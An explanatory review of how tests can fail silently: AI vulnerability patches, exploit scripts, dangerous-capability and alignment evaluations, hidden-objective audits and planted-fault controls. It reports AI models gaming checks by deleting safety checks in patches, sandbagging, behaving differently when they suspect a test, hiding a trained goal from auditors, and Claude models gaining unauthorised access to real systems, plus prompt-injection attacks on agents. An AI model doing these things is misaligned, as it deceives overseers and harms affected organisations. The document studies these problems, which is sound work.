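When developers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test that describes what the program should now do with the input that used to crash it. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, used these tests to check AI-written patches for 209 vulnerabilities in 20 projects. Three repair systems, each run with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, produced 2,952 patches that stopped the original attack and passed the project's existing tests. But 1,250 of these patches (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests.

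One vulnerability was in a function in the programming language PHP that lists the numbers between two endpoints. The function crashed on some mixtures of numbers and text. The developers' fix converted the text to a number, as PHP's documentation specifies. An AI-written patch rejected the mixture with an error message, which stopped the crash but would break any website that relied on the conversion.

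Cases like this made up 54% of the failures. In another 41%, the patch changed a different function from the one the developers had repaired, which Yu and colleagues interpret as treating a symptom instead of the cause. Many of the patches counted in the 42.3% closed the security hole but damaged something else, so that figure is not the share that left an attacker a way in.

The figure could also be slightly too high. Some of the new tests require an exact output, so a sound patch with a differently worded error message might fail. But the researchers also compared the 1,702 passing patches with the developers' fixes, and judged that 172 of them got around a safety check instead of correcting the fault, in some cases by deleting the check. Adding these to the failures brings the share of wrong patches to 48%.

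Generating up to 30 patches per vulnerability did not always produce a correct one. For 28% of the vulnerabilities, some patches passed the basic checks, but all of those failed the new tests. An agent that keeps trying until the crash stops will eventually produce a patch that looks acceptable for many of these vulnerabilities, and the requester won't see that none of the attempts was correct.

### Attacking the patched program

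*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patches stop only the attack that the patcher has seen. One agent wrote a working attack on a known vulnerability, and a second agent patched the program until that attack failed. The first agent then looked for another way to exploit the same vulnerability in the patched program, and found one in 41 of 101 runs.

If an attack succeeded, the second agent had to improve the patch, and the cycle could repeat up to four times. The chance of finding another successful attack didn't fall steadily over the rounds. It was 41% in the first round, 37% in the second, 53% in the third and 50% in the fourth, although only 15 runs reached the third round and 8 reached the fourth. Four runs were still producing new attacks when they hit the limit.

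The 41% may include some attacks that were only slight variations on the original, because the software checked that each attack worked but not how much it differed from the original. This hardly matters when deciding whether to release the patch, since an attacker could still use a slight variation that works. Both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A stronger model might write better patches, but an attacker could use the stronger model too.

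Iranmanesh and colleagues avoid one common mistake by recording three possible outcomes for each attack:

- The attack runs and the vulnerability is still there.
- The attack runs and the patched program blocks it.
- The test is inconclusive, for example because the program didn't build or the test ran out of time.

Only the second outcome counts in favour of a patch. A yes-or-no test would give the same mark to a repair and to a patch that stopped the program from building.

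The attacking agent's search is limited, so a patch may still be unsafe when the agent finds nothing new. The team therefore tested the finished patches on attacks that neither agent had seen, all of which the developers' official fixes blocked. On average, the improved patches blocked 84.7% of these attacks, compared with 78.1% for patches that an agent had written in a single pass. Three vulnerabilities ended without an accepted patch and counted as zero, but they account for only about 3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which the improved patches fell short of 100%.

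Fixes written by people also leave gaps. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, the researchers found an attack that still worked after the official fix. Developers had already closed 14 of these gaps in later versions, one of them nine and a half years after the first fix.

### When the program still works but the hole remains

A patch can also keep the program working without fixing the vulnerability. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, asked a Gemini Flash model for five patches for each of 64 vulnerabilities in Java programs. The patches averaged 0.83 out of 1 for preserving the program's functions, but 0.25 for security.

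Only 33 of the 319 patches (10.3%) passed all the project's tests while leaving the hole open, although these averages suggest that such patches are typical. Another 164 (51.4%) left the hole open and failed at least one test, 79 (24.8%) were fully correct, and 42 did not compile. The functionality score is the share of tests that a patch passes, so a patch that fails one test in a thousand scores 0.999, even though a developer who ran the tests would see the failure.

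A developer who accepted every patch that passed the project's tests would have put 112 patches into use. Of those, 33 (29%) would have been silent failures that left the software open to attack.

In the study by Yu and colleagues, by contrast, every accepted patch stopped the known attack, and the most common fault was damage to the program's behaviour. This is probably largely because their repair systems started from a working attack, whereas Al-Maamari's model received only the code and the type of flaw. An agent that can repeatedly test patches against the attack will tend to produce ones that stop it, even if they cause other problems. The programming languages and models also differed, so the comparison is imperfect.

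### Putting the hole back

The result "the exploit no longer works" could mean that the patch succeeded or that the exploit script broke. To tell these apart, a tester can run the same exploit three times:

1. On the original program, where it should work.
2. On the patched program, where it should fail.
3. On the program with the patch removed, where it should work again.

To show that a patch stops an exploit, the exploit has to succeed before the patch is applied, fail with it in place, and succeed again once it is removed. The first run rules out an exploit that never worked. The third rules out one that stopped working for a reason unrelated to the patch, such as an expired password or a server that had shut down.

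Wu and colleagues used this test on patches for 23 vulnerabilities, and all 23 passed, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 11 of the vulnerabilities were in an independent project, and the rest came from two small exercises. The agent that ran each test also copied out the results, and the team did not rerun the tests. Even if the 23 results were independent of one another and copied correctly, up to 12% of such patches could fail the test, using the 95% confidence bound that the rule of three approximates.

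Wu and colleagues present this test as a protection against patches that break the build, but it doesn't catch them by itself. If a patch stops the program from starting, the exploit fails, and it works again once the tester removes the patch. A correct patch would give the same results. The tester therefore also needs to send the patched program a normal request that uses the repaired feature.

| What happened | Exploit fails with the patch | Exploit works again without it | Normal request works with the patch |
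|---|---|---|---|
| The patch removed the flaw | yes | yes | yes |
| The exploit script broke permanently | yes | **no** | yes |
| The patch stopped the program from starting | yes | yes | **no** |
| The patch deleted the feature | yes | yes | **no** |
| The patch blocks only this exploit | yes | yes | yes |

The first and last rows are identical, so only a different attack can tell them apart. The new attacks by Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore provide evidence that no number of repeats of the original exploit could. A fault that lasted only for the second run, such as a brief network failure, would also look like a repair, but repeating the whole cycle would make that explanation unlikely.

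### When the exploit test is wrong

The two-sided test assumes that the exploit script correctly reports whether the attack succeeded. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) checked this assumption on a published benchmark of 102 known vulnerabilities, each with a script that was supposed to reproduce it. For 30 cases that showed some sign of a vulnerability, Chen ran the script on a version with the official fix. The sign should have disappeared, but it remained in 20 cases. In a separate check, 7 of 19 scripts still reported an attack when given harmless input.

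Some scripts caused the crash themselves by misusing the program, so they would have crashed any version of it. Others had the wrong target. In 58 of the 102 cases, the script named a different vulnerability from the one in its folder's title.

These are false alarms, which would make a good repair look like a failure in a test of a new patch. A script that overlooks a successful attack is more dangerous, and Chen found some of those too. In one case, an attack on the logging library Log4j succeeded, but the script reported that nothing had happened because it was waiting for a file that the attack never created. If the script had first been run on a patched program, its report would have looked like proof of a repair.

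Chen then compared the scripts' verdicts with the results from the fixed versions and counted a sign as genuine if it disappeared after the official fix.

| Script's verdict | Cases | Genuine | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vulnerability triggered" | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| No such message | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| All cases | 30 | 10 | 33% |

The verdicts were almost useless, since a case was about as likely to be genuine whichever verdict the script gave. With so few cases, the scripts' true sensitivity could be anywhere from 31% to 83%. The results also come from a single benchmark, so they are weak evidence about other exploit scripts.

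Chen's own control also had a weakness. In some cases, the "fixed" version relied on software sources so old that they no longer supplied the fix. Those programs may still have been vulnerable, and if so, the script correctly reported an attack. The count of 20 failures out of 30 is therefore probably too high.

Two cases passed all of Chen's checks. In both, the sign matched the known effect of the vulnerability and disappeared with harmless input and after the official fix. Chen had not run every check on every case, so more might have passed.

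Testers can do the same for any older vulnerability that has a reliable fix. A newly discovered one has no official fix yet, and they can't use the agent's patch instead, because that is what they are testing. They can still confirm that the script reports a successful attack on the original program and doesn't report one when the input is harmless. To learn whether it would wrongly report an attack on a properly repaired program, they would need a repair they already trust.

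## What can a test of an AI model show when it finds no danger?

Developers test AI models before release to learn whether a model could, for example, help someone make a weapon or work against its users. They usually hope for the result "no dangerous behaviour observed", because then the release can go ahead.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model would secretly copy confidential files while tidying a company's server. The developer runs the model 200 times in a simulated company and sees no copying. At least four explanations fit this result.

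| Explanation | What happened in the 200 runs | What to expect in real use |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | It could not have got past the file permissions | No copying, until it gets better tools or a stronger model replaces it |
| The model lacks the tendency | It could have copied the files but didn't | Little or no copying in similar situations |
| The test was broken | The file tool crashed, or the log did not record copying | Unknown |
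| The model suspected a test | It held back because it might have been watched | Unknown |

If a model copies no files in 200 test runs, the rule of three puts its rate of copying below about 1.5%. This bound holds only if the test could record a copied file and the model behaved as it would in real use. A model whose tools have crashed will also produce clean runs, just as an agent that did nothing on τ-bench never issued a forbidden refund.

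### Getting a model to show what it can do

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, through better prompts, tools, more computing time or extra training on the kind of task being tested. If elicitation is poor, a test of a dangerous ability gives a low score, which looks like good news.

Flaws in a test's setup can make a model look much less capable than it is. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) gave five small open models 200 school maths problems and limited each answer to 320 tokens (words or pieces of words). One model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached this limit on 29.8% of the questions and usually wrote its final answer in a different format from the one requested. It scored 71%. When they raised the limit to 768 tokens and changed the grading program to accept the other format, it scored 93%. The number of answers marked wrong fell from 58 to 14, so about three-quarters of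 the apparent failures came from the setup.

Another model, SmolLM2-1.7B, had also run out of room on 14.5% of the questions, but the same changes raised its score only from 47.5% to 48.5%, so its low score mostly reflects its ability. Nobody could have used the first set of scores to tell the two cases apart.

Qwen2.5-7B's first score was also well below its published one, but testers measuring a dangerous ability in a new model usually have no published score to compare with.

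A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, split into two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform in certain conditions. The other team could not reliably identify those models. Training the sandbagging models on a single correct example restored their full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. A jump in score after training is therefore poor evidence that a model was sandbagging. The training is still useful for estimating how dangerous a model could be, because the higher score is the better estimate whether or not the model was sandbagging.

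The strongest models now also pass too many tests of ability for those tests to show their limits. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper limit on what the model could do, but the model did too well. METR still judged, reasonably, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on how well the results fitted the trend from earlier models, and on having seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, rather than on a test that the model had failed.

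### A trial that few people could pass

Testers can also measure a dangerous ability by giving people access to a model and seeing whether they do better with it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. Together, the tasks represented a workflow for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the core of that workflow.

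In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) finished, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group (P = 0.759). From those counts, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8. The trial therefore could not rule out that AI nearly triples a novice's chance of finishing, or that it cuts the chance by four-fifths.

So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a one in four chance of a significant result even if AI had doubled the completion rate. The individual tasks were more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% (P = 0.059). In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

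Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion but were associated with a modest benefit. The claim of a modest benefit seems fair, but "did not substantially increase" is too strong if it means that a substantial increase is unlikely, since the interval for a typical task includes more than a doubling.

A third group helped by an experienced biologist would have been a useful positive control. If that group had also rarely finished, the workflow was probably too hard for anyone to learn in the time available, and the null result would be weak evidence about AI. The trial took place between June and August 2025, so it doesn't show how much newer models would help.

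### When a failed attack flatters a defence

Developers test a model's defences by attacking them. A failed attack may mean that the defence works, as its builder hopes, or that the attack was weak.

Research on image recognition showed over several years that a defence can survive standard attacks and still be weak. An attacker can often make a program mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Many researchers proposed defences, attacked them with standard methods and reported that the attacks failed. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference and found that seven disrupted the signal that standard attacks follow but left the weaknesses in place. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The field's advice was then to tailor the attack to the defence. But in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke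 13 more defences, even though most of the defences' creators had tried to follow that advice.

Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to check the attack itself. It plants a weakness that any adequate attack should find:

1. Take the defended program and one picture. Keep the part that turns the picture into internal features, but remove the part that chooses a label.
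2. Make a set of slightly altered pictures, all within the limit on how much an attacker may change.
3. Train a new final part with just two labels. It gives the original and most of its close neighbours one label, and at least one other allowed picture the second label.
4. Run the attack on this modified program. A picture that changes the label certainly exists, so an attack that can't find one is too weak.

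The tester repeats this for many pictures and compares the attack with random guessing, because finding a weakness with an attack proves little if random guessing also finds it.

The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed it. The 11 reports of success were therefore very weak evidence that the defences worked, and their writers could have discovered this before publishing. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the real weakness may be harder to find than the planted one.

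Researchers have since made the same mistake with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 defences against prompts that make a model break its rules or follow an attacker's instructions. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that attacks almost never worked. Nasr and colleagues' own attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

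An attack can also fail because the model isn't good enough to carry it out, which Evtimov and colleagues (2025) call "security by incompetence". Their benchmark, WASP, tests web agents on pages where an attacker has hidden instructions. The agents began to follow those instructions in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and setup, but finished the attacker's task in only 0% to 17%.

A benchmark that recorded only completed attacks would have given every one of those agents at least 83% for security, without distinguishing an agent that ignored the attacker from one that obeyed but got lost on the website. The difference matters when the developer upgrades the model. An agent that ignores hidden instructions may well keep ignoring them, but one that gets lost becomes more dangerous as it gets better at using websites. Newer agents are far more capable than those in the study, so a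 low rate of completed attacks in 2025 is no reason for confidence today.

### Models that suspect a test

If a model can do harm, testers want to know whether it tends to. AISI, for example, has simulated an AI company that uses models for its own safety research, to see whether Claude Mythos Preview and three other models would sabotage the work. Such a test is informative only if the model behaves in the simulation roughly as it would in a real company.

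Models now often consider whether they are being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's report on pre-release testing, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. In one of the pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

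The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites the figure Anthropic had reported for the earlier Mythos Preview, about 29%. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't measure how fast suspicion is growing. Part of the difference may reflect how artificial each test looked.

A model may consider the possibility that it is being evaluated without believing it or acting on it, but there is evidence that considering it can change behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) altered models' written reasoning and found that the models took fewer hidden, forbidden actions when the reasoning mentioned being evaluated, and more when it did not.

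In the file-copying example, suppose the model considered that it might be in a test in 96% of the 200 runs, leaving only eight in which it didn't. Zero copies in eight runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%, rather than the 1.5% that the full 200 seemed to give. This reading is pessimistic, since the model may have behaved normally in many of the other 192 runs. It also assumes that the model wrote down every suspicion. If it didn't, even the eight runs may not count.

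Believing it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected it to the open internet. A model that thinks the systems around it are simulated may do things it would refuse to do to a real company. Testers therefore can't correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested by assuming that it always behaves somewhat worse in real use.

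### METR and Anthropic on how much the tests would reveal

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. It moved its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out. (A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

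METR had already questioned such ratings. In a review of Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but disagreed about the "sensitivity of the alignment assessment", Anthropic's set of tests for harmful tendencies. METR thought the model might have behaved better because it suspected a test, and knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Together these suggested that other misbehaviour might remain undiscovered.

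Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of safeguards or training. They considered the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If they were right, Anthropic might have given the same rating whether the risk was low or somewhat higher.

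The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on more than tests to argue that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such an oversight "unlikely". Anthropic's experiments with deliberately adversarial training and its knowledge of how it trained these particular models each make it "somewhat unlikely". The report separately argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

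The four grounds are probably not fully independent. If models have been behaving well because they suspect they are being tested, that would undermine both the latest assessment and much of the reassuring experience with earlier models. The arguments from training would be less affected, but Anthropic considers those the weaker ones. Anthropic also lists as limitations of its report that models may suspect tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than it believes.

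The two organisations agree on the likely level of risk and on what could make the estimate wrong, but they disagree about how much the tests contribute to the reassurance. If METR is right that the reassurance comes mostly from the models' limited ability, it will weaken as models improve, even if every later alignment assessment also finds nothing. METR had difficulty setting an upper limit for Mythos 5, which suggests that this could happen before anyone can measure it.

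### What counts as a clean record

In its earlier review, METR drew some confidence from Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Real use avoids some of the problems of a test, but how much a clean record shows depends on whether anyone would have noticed an incident.

One of Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents involved an early version of that same model. It happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. The company had first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the AI agent doing the search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. The fourth incident was in that set. (It happened during an evaluation, not in public use, so METR's statement was still correct.)

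Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

The search found all four known incidents, which served as positive controls, and this is much better evidence than an empty result alone. But a search that finds only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so unfamiliar kinds of incident may be harder for it to find.

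### Hiding a goal for auditors to find

Testers can measure the sensitivity of an alignment audit by training a model to have a hidden goal and seeing whether auditors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated system that scores its answers, and to avoid revealing this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal.

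The three teams that could examine the model's internal parameters and training data all found the goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model as an ordinary customer would, did not. Four teams and one goal are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result suggests that a report of no danger deserves much less weight from outside testers with ordinary access than from people who can look inside the model.

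Automated auditors can repeat such a test many times. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that an AI agent found the same planted goal in 13% of its investigations. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

These numbers can be used in the formula for an empty result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal of this kind, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. The chance is still 8.8% after one agent finds nothing, and 6.1% after the combined investigation finds nothing. Today's auditing agents are surely better than those of 2025, but the models they audit have also improved, so the old rates can't simply be adjusted upwards.

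The rate also depends on how researchers planted the goal. *AuditBench* (2026), which includes 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, found that success varied greatly with the method used to train the behaviour into the model. Nobody knows which of these methods, if any, produces something like a goal that arises by accident during ordinary training. Researchers choose a planted goal and can describe it in a sentence, but an accidental one might be vaguer and appear only in unusual situations.

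### When the planted problem is an answer sheet

Opoku and Banahene used planting to study contamination, a less alarming problem that occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training. A contaminated model's score overstates its ability, so both its developer and the benchmark's users hope to see no sign of contamination.

Their audit rewrites each question in two ways, keeping the numbers and the answer. A model that has memorised the published wording should do better on that wording than on the rewrites. They also wrote private questions that no model could have seen, to measure how much a rewrite alone changes the score. They audited five open models on two benchmarks and found no convincing sign of contamination.

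To see whether the method could detect contamination, they planted some in two even smaller models from different families. They trained each model ten times with some of the published questions in the training data and ten times with similar arithmetic practice instead. The table shows how much the planted questions increased each model's advantage on the published wording.

| Model | Increase in advantage | 95% interval |
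|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 2.0 points | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.3 points | −1.8 to 10.4 |

The audit clearly detected the contamination only in SmolLM2. The estimate for Qwen was larger, but Qwen's results varied about four times as much between training runs, so the interval includes zero.

The rule for declaring a real model contaminated was even stricter, because it also had to allow for the effect of rewriting. In simulations with a planted ten-point advantage, the rule detected the advantage in only 5% of audits on the maths benchmark and 11% on the science benchmark. It hardly ever raised a false alarm. If there was a 30% chance beforehand that a model had such an advantage, a clean result on the maths benchmark would lower that chance to 29%.

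Even a larger audit of this kind would miss much of the problem. Opoku and Banahene trained four models on 100 of the published maths questions. Compared with questions left out of training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the published wording and by 19 points on rewrites the models had never seen. The audit measures only the six-point difference. For one model, StableLM-2, accuracy rose more on the rewrites, so the audit's estimate had the wrong sign.

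The planting can fail too. Researchers trained StableLM-2 on questions from the multiple-choice science benchmark, each paired with the letter of its correct answer. The usual measure of training progress looked excellent, but accuracy on those questions fell by 18 points. The scoring program checked which answer's text the model rated most likely and never showed it the letters, so learning the letters could not raise its score.

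Opoku and Banahene had decided beforehand that the experiment would count only if training raised accuracy by at least five points relative to other questions. It did not, so they drew no conclusion about the audit. Without that rule, they might have judged the audit on a model that had never learned the answers.

They then trained the model on the text of the correct answers. They disclose that their plan had ruled out another attempt on this benchmark. This time accuracy rose by 49 points relative to untouched questions, but the audit still found nothing, with an estimated advantage of −2 points (interval −11 to 7). The audit's rewrites had changed the questions but kept the answer options word for word, so the memorised answers worked equally well on the original and rewritten versions.

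## Which checks work, and what does each one miss?

A procedure can fail silently because it never ran, ran on the wrong object, was too weak, lost its result on the way to the report, or answered the wrong question. The table shows which checks best expose each cause.

| Cause | Check | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ran | Do-nothing run: submit an empty answer and see whether it passes | One run, nearly free | Other answers that take no work, such as a constant |
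| Never ran | Log reading: look for the step that should have happened | Minutes per run, or a fee for a model to read thousands | Steps that look normal but did the wrong thing |
| Wrong object | Positive control: try a case known to contain the effect | One run, plus finding such a case | A fault that affects only the real case |
| Wrong object | Undoing the change: remove it and see whether the old result returns | One or two runs | A change that breaks everything while it is in place |
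| Too weak | Planted faults: insert many and count how many the procedure finds | Many runs, plus making realistic faults | Faults unlike the planted ones |
| Result lost | Evidence attached to each claim: ask for the command and output behind it | Little to produce, more to read | Findings that never became claims |
| Wrong question | Negative control: try a case known not to contain the effect | One run | A procedure that never reports anything |
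| Wrong question | Independent reimplementation: have someone else redo the work from the original request | As much as the first attempt | Misunderstandings that both share |

Positive and negative controls work best as a pair. A program that always prints "bug found" passes the positive control but fails the negative one, and a program that always prints "no bug found" does the reverse.

Planting faults is the only check that measures sensitivity. The other checks are mainly for finding a broken procedure, and most of them take less work, so it makes sense to start with them.

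### Do planted faults predict real ones?

If a team finds 15 of 20 planted bugs, whether it would also find three-quarters of the real ones depends on how similar the two kinds are. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined this with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they took a set of tests that had missed it and added a test that exposed it. If the small changes planted in mutation testing are a good substitute for real faults, the improved set should also catch more of those changes.

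It did so for 73% of the real faults. For another 17%, the researchers couldn't think of a suitable kind of planted change. The remaining faults would need changes that the usual tools don't make. In one of these faults, a developer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last.

Even where planted changes worked as a substitute for real faults, few of them mattered. When the added test ran no new lines of code, it caught only two more planted changes on average. A team that plants a small random sample could easily miss the ones that resemble a given real fault.

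Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, argued that larger test sets catch more real faults and more planted ones simply because they have more tests. Among sets of the same size, catching planted faults correlated only weakly with catching real ones. But the sets that caught the most planted faults still found significantly more real faults than random sets of the same size.

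Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) rejected the objection in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. Four of them had also worked on the 2014 study. They argue that researchers shouldn't hold the number of tests fixed, because it is tied to how thorough the tests are. A developer who wants to catch more planted changes usually has to write more tests, and large test sets that catch very little are rare in practice.

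This dispute matters less to someone who has just read "no bug found". In both sides' data, tests that catch more planted faults tend to find more real ones, but neither side's results justify assuming that tests which catch 75% of planted faults will catch 75% of real ones. A low score is therefore a serious reason to doubt "no bug found", stronger than the reassurance a high score gives.

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, a 2021 study, observed that developers who regularly see faults planted in their code start writing stronger tests in anticipation of them. That is good for the software, but their mutation testing scores may rise faster than their ability to find other kinds of fault.

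### Planted bugs are often too easy

A control that is easier to catch than a real error makes a check look more sensitive than it is. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) measured this effect for AI models that review chip designs. Twelve models reviewed the same designs with two kinds of bug: mistakes a language model had made while writing the code, and small planted changes such as a swapped operator. They missed 28 of 504 real mistakes (5.6%) but 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Unlike a swapped operator, which changes one visible symbol, the real mistakes were part of code a model had written to look right.

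The reviewers also rejected about 22% of the correct designs. A reviewer who rejects many designs will miss few bugs, so their low miss rates are less impressive than they seem. A test that used only designs with planted bugs would not have revealed these false alarms.

The gap was much larger in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tested five models on reviewing ordinary software. The F1 score, which combines the share of bugs a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right, was 92% lower on real code changes alone than on planted bugs. The planted bugs typically took up five lines, with one bug in each sample. The models also did far worse on large code changes, so size probably explains part of the gap.

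Fuzzing has the same problem. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) examined LAVA, a tool that automatically plants bugs in programs, and found that modern fuzzers could detect them with simple techniques. Later versions of LAVA planted bugs that were harder to find but still differed significantly from real ones.

Planted faults are not always easier to detect than real ones. Andrews (2005) found that automatically planted faults resembled real ones, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. A team can avoid some of this uncertainty by putting back real bugs that developers have already fixed, as Just and colleagues did. Those bugs are realistic, but they exclude bugs that nobody has found yet.

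### Controls that share a fault or look like controls

A control can't expose a fault it shares with the procedure. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should take over code review from people, but acknowledges that a family of models may miss the same vulnerabilities it tends to write. If that family also plants the bugs used to test its reviewing, it may plant only kinds it can find. The paper recommends having several agents, perhaps built on different models, approve each change. This helps only when at least one of them catches the problem, and all eight leading models tested by Yang and colleagues missed the same 23 vulnerabilities.

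An agent may also recognise a control. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates bugs planted in machine-learning code on a five-point scale of realism. Bugs with the lowest rating are open sabotage, with invented comments to justify them. Those in the middle are suspicious uses of real techniques, such as shuffling a model's training inputs without shuffling their labels. Those with the highest rating look like honest mistakes. If an agent finds only the open sabotage, that is little evidence that it can find the more realistic bugs.

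*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) warns that planted code may differ in style from the code around it, which could help a model find the bug without understanding it. The benchmark also assumes that the original code had no vulnerabilities, so a model that finds one there loses points for a false alarm.

Carefully planted bugs can look natural, at least to people. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tested whether experts with more than five years of Python experience could tell planted bugs from natural ones, and found no evidence that they reliably could. But a model might notice patterns that people miss, and a planted bug that looks natural can still be easier to find than a real one.

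### A code-review study that withdrew its own result

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared four ways of using AI to review code. Each method reviewed eight files, each with a planted defect, three times. An outside tool found the defect in 9 of its 24 runs. Kwon's own system found it in 14 runs with one pass, in 18 when a second pass could see another model's findings, and in 22 when the second pass could not see them.

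The difference between 22 and 14 is weaker evidence than p = 0.017 on a standard test would usually indicate, because the test treats the 24 runs as independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of method and file, the method found the defect in all three runs or in none, so the repeats added little information.

Kwon therefore compared the methods file by file. The better method found the defect more often in five files, and the two tied in the other three. If the methods were equally good, the chance that all five differences would go the same way is:

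2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

That is above the usual 5% limit. The p-value for another result, the difference between 18 and 9, rose from 0.019 to 0.109. Kwon withdrew both claims of a difference but did not claim that the methods were equally good. Running the same eight files more often would not solve the problem. Kwon estimates that 80% power would require 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the difference.

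The outside tool also returned nothing in 7 of its 24 runs. Excluding those runs raises its detection rate from 38% (9 of 24) to 53% (9 of 17), compared with 75% for the method that found the defect 18 times. Whether to exclude them depends on whether the tool or the experiment's setup caused the empty output. Readers need both rates because part of the other method's apparent advantage may come from the outside tool malfunctioning.

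Another control tested the model that judged whether the reviewers' claims were true. Kwon mixed in 206 invented claims at three intended levels of difficulty, and the model rejected them all. The perfect score at every level suggested that the invented claims were too easy to spot, and some of them referred to things that did not exist in the code.

Kwon then made 12 harder fakes by slightly altering true claims, for example by changing a number or moving a problem to another place. The model rejected all 12, although Kwon had predicted it would reject 40% to 75%, and it accepted 11 of 12 unaltered claims. But six of the fakes described the code as correct, which made them easy to spot among reports of defects. Only the other six were a real test, and a judge that missed 39% of such fakes would still reject all six about 5% of the time.

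The model could also have recognized the fakes by their labels, since the identifiers of the original fakes contained the word "SEED". Kwon replaced these with meaningless identifiers and shuffled the claims, and the model still rejected all 12 fakes in that test. An early version of the harder test had a similar leak, which Kwon fixed before scoring it.

### Measuring a check from start to finish

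A procedure with several steps can miss a real effect at any of them, so its sensitivity has to be measured for the whole procedure. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for a method that looks for kinds of task on which an apparently better agent setup loses its advantage. The method searches for a weakness in one set of tasks, then tests it on another.

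In simulations with 200 groups of results, the researchers planted a weakness. The search picked out the right kind of task in 92.1% of trials, and the second step confirmed the weakness in 70.1% of those:

0.921 × 0.701 = 0.646

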